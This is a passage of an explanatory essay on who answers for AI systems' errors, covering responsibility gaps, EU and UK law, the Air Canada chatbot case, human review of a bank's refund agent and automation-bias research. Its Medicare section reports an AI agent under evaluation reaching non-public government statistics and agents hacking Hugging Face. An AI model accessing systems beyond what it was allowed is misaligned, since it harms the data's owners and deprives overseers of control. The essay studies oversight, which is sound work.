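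Daniel Tigard (2021) questions whether machines are wholly beyond responsibility. Holding someone responsible can mean resenting them, demanding an explanation or correcting them so that they behave better, and people can at least correct a machine. Christian List (2021) compares advanced AI with companies, which the law treats as responsible although they have no feelings of their own. The comparison is of limited use for present systems. A company owns assets that a court can seize and employs people who mind if it loses its licence, but a customer who sued the refund agent would collect nothing because it owns nothing.

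Even if responsibility gaps exist, they may do less harm than Sparrow feared. Königs argues that neither their likely consequences nor the ethics of war gives a convincing reason for alarm. Maximilian Kiener (2022) suggests that people can choose to answer for a machine's behaviour even when they weren't at fault. This could satisfy a customer who wants an explanation and an apology, but some victims want someone to blame, and volunteering to answer for the machine doesn't make a person blameworthy.

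For the refund agent, then, any gap probably affects only blame. The examiner can ask why the bank let a system with this search tool send money unsupervised, and the answer concerns decisions people made. She doesn't have to show that someone could have predicted the payment to the wrong Lopez.

### Many hands

Several people may have contributed to the misdirected refund, and any of them could have prevented it. An engineer built a search that skipped closed accounts. A tester tried it only on invented customers who all had different names. A manager approved the launch after a short trial, and the provider supplied a model that accepted a matching name without requiring an account number.

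The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Several people each had some control, and outsiders can't easily tell who contributed what. It is easy to confuse with the responsibility gap, because an investigator may struggle to name a culprit there too, but in that case the reason is that nobody had enough control. Better records help with the problem of many hands, especially if they trace the payment back to the people who started or approved it, but they can't help with a responsibility gap because there is no culprit to find.

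Bovens adds that people often leave an organisation before their decisions go wrong. He describes four ways for a forum to proceed:

- It can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids having to identify anyone.
- It can start with the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally.
- It can hold any member to account for what the whole group did. Bovens thinks this is rarely fair, except perhaps in small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet.
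- It can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the fairest approach.

Judging individuals is the hardest approach to carry out because it takes detailed evidence, and a forum that insists on it may end up holding nobody accountable. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain couldn't see them from the bridge, and managers had rejected requests for a warning light. An official inquiry criticised the company at every level, but a manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because the law then required proof that a sufficiently senior individual was personally guilty.

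The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 for holding companies responsible in their own right because, he thought, the blame that individuals deserve can add up to less than the harm warrants. A British law passed the same year lets a jury convict a company of manslaughter for gross failures in how its senior managers ran or organised its activities.

Holding the company responsible has a drawback too, because staff can avoid personal blame while shareholders pay the fine. If a forum is under pressure and looks for an individual to hold responsible, it may also blame the operator closest to the accident instead of the people who designed the work.

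### How the law assigns responsibility in advance

Legislators can decide beforehand who must take precautions and who will pay for harm a machine causes, without settling whether anyone is truly to blame. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Assigning these duties in advance also makes a responsibility gap less likely, since people who know they will have to answer for a system have a reason to keep it under control.

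The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers and deployers. A provider must manage the system's risks, test and document it, and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and report risks to the provider. For most companies, fines for violations can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

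A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank bought the refund agent ready-made and then used it to decide who could have an overdraft, it would probably become a provider. It would then have those duties even though another company had built the model.

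British financial law also makes senior managers personally responsible. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it will apply existing rules, including its regime for senior managers, instead of writing new ones for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025). If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the senior manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure, because Parliament dropped a plan to make managers prove their innocence before the regime began in 2016. A manager who tested the refund agent and acted on warning signs would therefore have a defence even if the bank had broken the rules.

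Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person behind the wheel generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. They still have to arrange insurance and take over when the car gives them adequate warning. An "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer or software developer, becomes responsible for keeping the car up to the required safety standard. If the car runs a red light, the authorities can act against this company without proving that an engineer foresaw it. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

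Britain handles compensation separately. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays anyone injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to wait while the insurer, the manufacturer and the software company argue.

The new EU Product Liability Directive also lets people claim compensation without proving fault. It covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so a patient could claim against the maker of a defective diagnostic system even if the maker had been careful. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, which is difficult when the maker has all the technical evidence.

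Under the directive, if the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as logs. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

The rule is less clear about logs that never existed, since a company can't disclose what it doesn't have. But a court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove. A manufacturer that keeps no logs may then lack the evidence to rebut the presumption.

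Lopez couldn't use the directive, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not the loss of 45 dollars on its own. Her claim would rest on her contract with the bank and on consumer law, as would most ordinary disputes over a bank's automated services.

### The chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

When his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which was to refuse such requests after the passenger had travelled. Moffatt booked at full price and applied for the reduction with a screenshot of the chat, but the airline refused.

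Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada negligent and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It said Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another.

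The case fits Bovens's definition well. Air Canada had to defend its conduct before a tribunal that could question it, judge it and make it pay. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the airline had provided no evidence that it had. The tribunal never had to decide whether anyone could have predicted that particular answer.

But Moffatt never learned why the chatbot was wrong, and Air Canada didn't explain what kind of system it was. The tribunal was deciding only his claim, so it had no reason to investigate how many other passengers had received the same answer, as a regulator could have. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though the argument that a company's chatbot is a separate legal entity is unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

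### The OpenAI agent and Medicare

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says this happened during an evaluation, while the model was searching for answers, and that the agent accessed no personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August while reviewing earlier incidents after its agents hacked Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

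For those twelve weeks, nobody outside the company could ask about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In Bovens's terms, no working accountability relationship existed until the actor, OpenAI, chose to begin one. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

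Kwon apologised before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to establish more of the facts. Asked why it hadn't contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to speak to their technical counterparts, as reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* (2026). These answers are more useful than the apology because they identify decisions the company can change. Kwon said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with incomplete information.

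The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". A parliamentary committee can't fine a company for a data breach, but the government is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law, so other consequences may follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, but the committee probably lost more publicity than information, since Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company.

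The responsibility-gap argument is somewhat persuasive for the breach itself. Kwon called it accidental, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the model would enter this particular website. But the company chose the test conditions. It has since added monitoring that raises an alarm when a model under test uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. Kwon said the monitoring had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This improvement suggests that OpenAI could have had more control in June, although the need for that control is easier to see in hindsight.

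The argument does not excuse the delay after August, even if it excuses what the model did. By then people at OpenAI knew about the breach, and they decided when to disclose it and to whom.

### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

Air Canada's argument and the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) abandoned advice both make it easy to think of software as a member of staff. In its June draft guidance, the FSB suggested adapting human resources controls to AI agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The phrase came at the end of a list of practical measures, such as giving each agent its own identifier and requiring human approval for larger payments. The FSB also stated that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the monitoring, so it was not proposing that agents should answer for themselves.

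The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, objected in July. GFMA (2026) accepted that some controls on agents might resemble those for employees, but wanted firms to focus on accountability, traceability and oversight in proportion to risk. By October, the phrase had been removed. According to CNA, the FSB said it had strengthened its advice on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest from financial firms and the distinct risks involved. It is unclear whether GFMA's objection was decisive.

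Comparing agents to employees was reasonable in some ways. Banks already limit what new staff may do, require different people to prepare and approve a payment, and remove access when someone leaves, and all of these controls work for an agent. Banks wouldn't have escaped liability under employment principles either, because an employer generally has to pay for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work.

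Comparing an agent to an employee fails for controls that depend on the employee's own interests and judgement. A clerk who fears dismissal may check a name twice, and one who receives an improper order can refuse it, report it and later testify about it. A bank can't assume an agent will do any of this. A manager who thinks of the agent as a colleague may supervise it too lightly and, when it fails, blame it for her own decision.

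### Moving responsibility to a vendor

The company that supplied the agent can agree by contract to reimburse the bank for refunds that go astray because of faults in its software, but the bank remains responsible to its customers. Lopez is not a party to that contract, and the bank still owes her 45 dollars even if the supplier refuses to pay or goes bankrupt. The EU's Product Liability Directive likewise prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

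A contract can also assign the provider specific tasks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's advice to banks, recommends a written "delegation of authority" that lists what a provider may and may not do with AI agents. In its example, a customer-service agent may answer questions and book appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. The refund agent would need wider authority, so its contract could include the limits of 50 and 500 dollars.

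For higher-risk uses, Mayer Brown suggests that the parties may limit the bank's remedies to material breaches while still requiring the provider to report actions outside the agent's authority. This usefully separates liability from accountability. If the provider's agent paid a customer 60 dollars without approval, the bank might recover nothing, but the provider would still have to report the payment. The bank could then check whether the agent had done the same for many other customers.

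Banks can't always get such terms. GFMA warns that even its members may lack bargaining power with AI providers, and that large language models mostly come from a few companies that don't share their training data or testing methods. It wants regulators to recognise "shared responsibility", in which model developers, cloud companies and banks each answer for what they can see and control. It also says that financial regulators often have no direct authority over providers, particularly those in other countries.

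GFMA speaks for firms that would benefit from lower expectations, but it is right that a bank can't inspect what its supplier keeps secret. That is no reason for the bank to answer for less, because it chose the supplier, decided what the agent could do, and can keep an agent it doesn't understand away from customers' money. If regulators excused banks for faults inside a supplier's model, banks would have less reason to demand information, and customers might have nobody to turn to. The case for shared responsibility would be stronger if it meant adding duties for providers without removing the bank's, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems.

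British regulators have already penalised both a bank and one of its managers over a supplier's failure. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by SABIS, a company in the same corporate group. The platform failed at once, and many customers couldn't reach their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on SABIS's assurances that the platform was ready without making sure that TSB had checked them properly.

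## When human review preserves responsibility

Carlos Abarca accepted a supplier's assurance that TSB's new platform was ready. An employee who approves an AI agent's refunds can make the same kind of mistake several hundred times a day. For human oversight to work, she has to be able to understand each proposed refund, reject or correct it, and stop the system if necessary. If she can't, her approval gives the bank someone to hold responsible without making the refund any safer, and she may take the blame for an error she had no real chance of noticing.

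### Four levels of human involvement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of financial-market regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. It covers all types of AI, including agents, and is non-binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). It distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which Mondaq summarises. Applied to refunds, they would work like this:

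| Level | What the system may do | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | It makes recommendations but can't act on them | The agent recommends a refund, and an employee decides and pays |
| Human in the loop | It acts only if a person approves | The agent prepares a refund, which goes out once an employee approves it |
| Human on the loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The refund goes out after ten minutes unless an employee cancels it |
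| Human out of the loop | It acts without human involvement | The agent pays at once |

The bank's agent works at two of these levels. It pays refunds of up to 50 dollars with the human out of the loop and needs a human in the loop for larger ones. If the bank describes the whole agent as "human in the loop", that description is accurate only for the larger refunds.

The main difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is what happens when nobody responds. If the employee is at lunch, a refund that needs her approval is delayed and the customer gets impatient, while one that goes out unless she cancels it is sent unchecked.

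The levels don't measure how good the review is. IOSCO's definition of "on the loop" would cover an employee with two seconds to cancel a payment. The OCC's version is stricter, requiring a person who actively monitors the system and has the practical ability to intervene, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

The Mills Review, an FCA-commissioned report on AI in retail finance, uses a different scale with five levels, listed in Mondaq's *The Mills Review* (2026). At the highest level, the human is an "observer" while AI executes approved actions and logs them for review. In IOSCO's terms, the observer could be on the loop or out of the loop, depending on whether they read the log in time to stop an action.

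Many financial firms still keep people in control. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that these firms used agents mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results may not hold for the whole sector.

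### What a reviewer needs

If the employee reviewing a 120-dollar refund sees only the amount and the agent's reason, "fee charged in error", she can judge whether the reason is plausible but not whether it is true. She could check it if she also had the customer's messages, the dates on the account and the current fee table. The table should come from the bank's own files, because a table from the agent's search could leave them both relying on the outdated February version.

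She also needs competence, which here means knowing the fee rules and the mistakes this agent tends to make. People can lose a skill if software does most of the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall.

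A reviewer's knowledge is of little use unless she has time to apply it and the authority to say no. She has less authority than her job description suggests if her bonus depends on clearing the queue, or if she must justify every rejection in writing but no approvals. She also needs the power to stop the action, so the payment has to wait for her decision. If she notices the same error in five refunds, she should be able to suspend the agent, not just reject those five.

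Philosophers have asked a broader question, which is when a machine's behaviour remains under human control at all. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons:

- **Tracking.** The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
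- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's behaviour to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

The refund agent failed the tracking condition on 10 March. The bank had decided that customers like this one deserved a refund, but the agent was using February's fee table, so the decision had no effect on what it did. The bank would fail the tracing condition if the manager who launched the agent thought it looked up refunds in a fixed table and the approver thought the manager had checked the agent.

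Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual actions. A well-tested agent with firm limits could satisfy both while it pays small refunds unsupervised, but an agent whose approver doesn't understand it could fail both. This makes the account more useful than counting approvals, but it is hard to apply because someone has to decide which reasons are "relevant" and how closely the agent must follow them. For example, the bank has a reason to save money, and the customer has a reason to want her 35 dollars.

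Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out narrower conditions for the person doing the oversight. Overseers need enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two conditions matter because an overseer with enough information and power can still fail. A tired employee may have every document she needs and stop reading them, while another may care only about emptying the queue. An examiner could ask about each condition separately, which is difficult with tracking.

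### Forty-five seconds per refund

Suppose the agent sends 600 proposals to one employee during a 7.5-hour shift. If she never takes a break, she has 45 seconds per proposal to read the customer's messages, find the dates on the account and compare them with the fee table.

If 2% of the proposals are wrong, she will see 12 wrong ones. About 4 wrong refunds will go out if she catches 70% of them, and about 10 if she catches 20%.

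The bank can't easily tell from its approval figures which of these reviewers it has. If neither ever rejects a correct refund, the better reviewer approves 98.6% of the proposals and the worse one 99.6%. A high approval rate proves little, because a careful reviewer of a good system would also approve nearly everything, but either figure might still make an examiner suspect that the reviewer approves everything.

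Rare errors are also harder to notice than common ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Checking refunds is a different task, but if the effect carries over, reviewers at a bank that cuts its agent's error rate from 10% to 2% may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

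### Experiments with doctors, bankers and caseworkers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for problems because the machine has reported none. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested it in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors were given correct suggestions, while the other half were given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

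The doctors given correct suggestions scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Training evidently hadn't protected them fully, although the trial can't show how they would have done without it. The trial was also small and used invented cases. Half the suggestions were wrong, which should have made the errors easier to notice than in a system that is right 98% of the time.

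In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger experiment in which about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, which suggests that improving the system achieved more than adding a reviewer.

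Time pressure does not always make automation bias more frequent. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology specialists estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the researchers found that wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't raise this rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The specialists had formed an opinion before they saw the advice, whereas the refund approver sees the agent's answer first.

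People may be no more likely to defer to an algorithm than to a human expert. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found that they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the tax authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm against parents who claimed childcare benefits, so the participants may have been unusually wary of algorithms. The result is not very reassuring for the bank, because an approver who defers equally to any confident adviser will still let wrong refunds through.

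Some of the best evidence that review can work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a score between 1 and 20 that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault produced some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's permission. In another study of the hotline, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

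The hotline staff had information the score left out, such as what the caller had said. Their case fits the results of an analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An approver who telephones the customer or opens the account may therefore add much more than one who rereads the agent's summary.

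AI can also help people do better than they would without it. The Swedish MASAI trial compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women for breast cancer. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers and standard screening found 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms. Radiologists made the decisions in both groups. The trial is strong evidence for using AI this way, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

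### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who misses an error may take the blame for the whole system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automated systems that had confused them.

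The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder test of the idea. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found serious faults in the car. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly, in part because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also programmed that software to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

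The NTSB also found that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme and that she had repeatedly looked down at it. She looked up about a second before the crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The case doesn't fully match Elish's description, because Vasquez had some control. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely looked at the video of operators. A person watching a system that seldom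 fails, alone and for hours, is likely to stop paying attention, and Uber did too little about that risk.

Vasquez could therefore deserve blame and still have carried too much of it. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) proposed that a person's responsibility for an AI system should be proportional to their ability and authority to control it. By that standard, the outcome in Tempe was lopsided, since the company that designed both the car and the job faced no criminal penalty. The refund approver would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone than Vasquez, who could have looked at the road, because nobody can read a long conversation and check an account in 45 seconds.

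### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found that many of them allowed risky systems on condition that a person supervised them. His argument runs as follows:

1. These policies assume that people can detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
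2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
3. The policies therefore give little protection, but they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use.
4. They also shift responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the staff who supervise it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm was appropriate at all, and then produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight worked. The public could examine both claims before the agency went ahead.

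The second premise is too general, as the Allegheny hotline suggests. A poor reviewer is better than none only if the bank keeps its other controls the same. In that case, a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors still stops 2 or 3 wrong refunds a day. But if the bank raises the agent's limit from 50 to 500 dollars because someone now approves the payments, customers could end up worse off than with the lower limit and no reviewer.

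Green's proposal allows human review that tests have shown to work, so the disagreement is partly about who has to provide the evidence. Airports already collect this kind of evidence with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of some passengers' bags and records whether security staff notice them.

A bank could do the same with refunds. If it secretly added 50 wrong proposals to the queue over a month and the approver caught 20, it could estimate her catch rate at around 40%, or more cautiously between 28% and 54%. The software would have to block any planted refund she approved. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, because an approver who easily notices a 400-dollar refund of a 35-dollar fee might still miss an out-of-date fee table.

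### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will be the main binding rule on oversight when the postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. For most remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

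Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article says how long a review should take or requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. The duty concerning automation bias is probably the weakest of these safeguards, since the Pakistani doctors had trained in using AI and still scored lower when it misled them.

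The OCC tells examiners in its November 2026 framework that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as real oversight. Capacity is the most useful of these criteria in the refund case, because an examiner can divide the length of a shift by the number of proposals to find the time available for each one. How much human involvement a system needs depends on its autonomy, the consequences of its actions and whether anyone can reverse them. Steptoe adds that overseeing an autonomous system may require the ability to suspend it promptly and restrict its permissions.

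The FSB focuses on which actions a person should review. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB's final text ties the intensity of oversight to the importance and risk of the use and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The refund agent's only trigger for approval is the amount of money. A bank could add others, such as a second refund to the same customer within a week or a customer whose name matches two accounts.

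Fatouros and colleagues propose sending actions to a person when they are high-impact, irreversible or low-confidence. In one example, an agent flags an email requesting a transfer of 184,000 euros as a possible impersonation of a client. It reports a confidence of 0.71 and recommends holding the payment, and the case goes to a human reviewer. But low confidence is a poor trigger by itself, because an agent that has retrieved the wrong fee table can still report high confidence in its answer.

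Well-chosen triggers can also give the reviewer more time for each proposal. Suppose they sent her 150 of the 600 proposals, including 8 of the 12 wrong ones, so that she had three minutes for each. If that raised her catch rate from 20% to 70%, about 6 wrong refunds would go out, including the 4 she never saw, instead of about 10.

GFMA, the trade body that opposed the phrase "synthetic employees", also objected to parts of the FSB's June draft on oversight, asking the FSB to avoid any wording that might require human oversight of every use of AI. It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, independent tests and comparison with other models may work better than manual steps that add no value. It also wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice rather than by whether a review step formally exists.

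GFMA's members would save money if regulators required fewer reviewers, but the numbers in the refund queue support its first point. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that the FSB had already taken some account of the limits of human review at scale in its June draft. A second AI system could check all 600 refunds without getting tired, though it might make the same mistake as the first if both used the same fee table. GFMA's second point is close to Green's position and may be hard for its own members to meet, because a bank can't show that its review is effective without measuring it.

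The FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice in October 2026. It found that firms using AI responsibly generally have clearly defined human oversight and triggers for escalation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it, so staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when problems appeared, National Law Review reports. The FCA also warned firms not to rely too heavily on human intervention. If people often have to intervene, the firm should consider changing the model or its use, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The European experiment with bankers and recruiters is consistent with this warning.

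The EU's draft Annex 22 on AI in drug manufacturing has the most specific rules on reviewers. The consultant Sachin Bhandari explains them in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Clause 3.3 applies when a model informs a human operator's decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly for that reason. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility, and the company should monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company keeps records of this work. The operator may have to review or test every output according to a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

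According to Bhandari, a company can test the model less if it monitors the human reviewer more. He considers monitoring harder because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Another clause requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company also has to measure how well its staff do the job now.

The draft drew about 1,300 comments and was still not final in early November 2026. It would exclude large language models from critical manufacturing work, so an agent like the refund agent could not operate there, even with a reviewer. But a bank could use the same method by writing the approver's duties into its description of the agent, rechecking a sample of her decisions and recording how often she was right. The bank would also need to review many decisions together, because some errors look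 reasonable one at a time, as a drug company found when its quality team approved a long series of misclassified factory deviations.

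## How purpose, assumptions and operating limits are defined

The drug company whose quality team approved the misclassified deviations (departures from a factory's normal procedures) was using its AI tool at a site unlike the one that supplied the tool's training data. Staff can easily miss such a mismatch if nobody has written down where the tool is supposed to work. Regulators use at least four terms for the limits on a system's proper use, and each term covers a different kind of limit.

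### Purpose, context, domain and permission

Under the EU's medical-device regulation and AI Act, a product's *intended purpose* is the use that its manufacturer or provider claims for it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It mainly limits the product's task. A company that sells software to detect skin cancer in photographs has to prove that the software can do so, but one that sells similar software for keeping an album of moles may avoid device law altogether, even if some users rely on it for a diagnosis. Because the seller chooses the wording, the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

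*Context of use* is the FDA's term for the role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. It determines how much evidence the model needs. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug decisions gives the example of a model that uses images to check whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. If the company also measures a sample of vials by another method, a mistake by the model matters less, so the company needs less evidence that the model works. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes this approach as establishing a model's credibility for a context rather than validating a system.

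An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it covers roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The first version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German authorities approved in 2021, drove only on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h. European aviation regulators also use the term for AI in aircraft.

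*Permitted use*, the OCC's term, limits what a system may do, which data it may use and who may use it. The bank sets these limits itself and can permit much less than the system is able to do.

| Term | What it limits | Who usually sets it | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Task | Provider | Answering questions about fees and handling refunds |
| Context of use | Evidence | Whoever submits the evidence | Deciding small refunds, with a nightly check against the ledger |
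| Operational design domain | Environment | Designer | Chats in English about open personal accounts |
| Permitted use | Authority | Deployer | Paying up to 50 dollars alone and up to 500 with approval |

A system can respect one of these limits while breaking another. If the agent pays a valid 60-dollar refund without approval, it does the right task in the right environment but exceeds its authority. If it pays a 35-dollar refund to a customer who writes in Portuguese, it has the authority, but nobody has tested whether it understands Portuguese. An examiner who asks only whether the bank used the agent "as intended" could miss both problems.

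### Assumptions as a contract

Computer scientists have a precise way of writing down what a system depends on, called an assume-guarantee contract. It consists of a pair (A, G), in which A is a set of assumptions about the world and G is what the system's makers promise if those assumptions hold. The idea goes back at least to 1969, when Tony Hoare published rules for proving what a program will do if certain conditions hold before it runs. Albert Benveniste and colleagues later developed it into a general theory of systems built from many components. A system M satisfies the contract if

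M ∩ A ⊆ G

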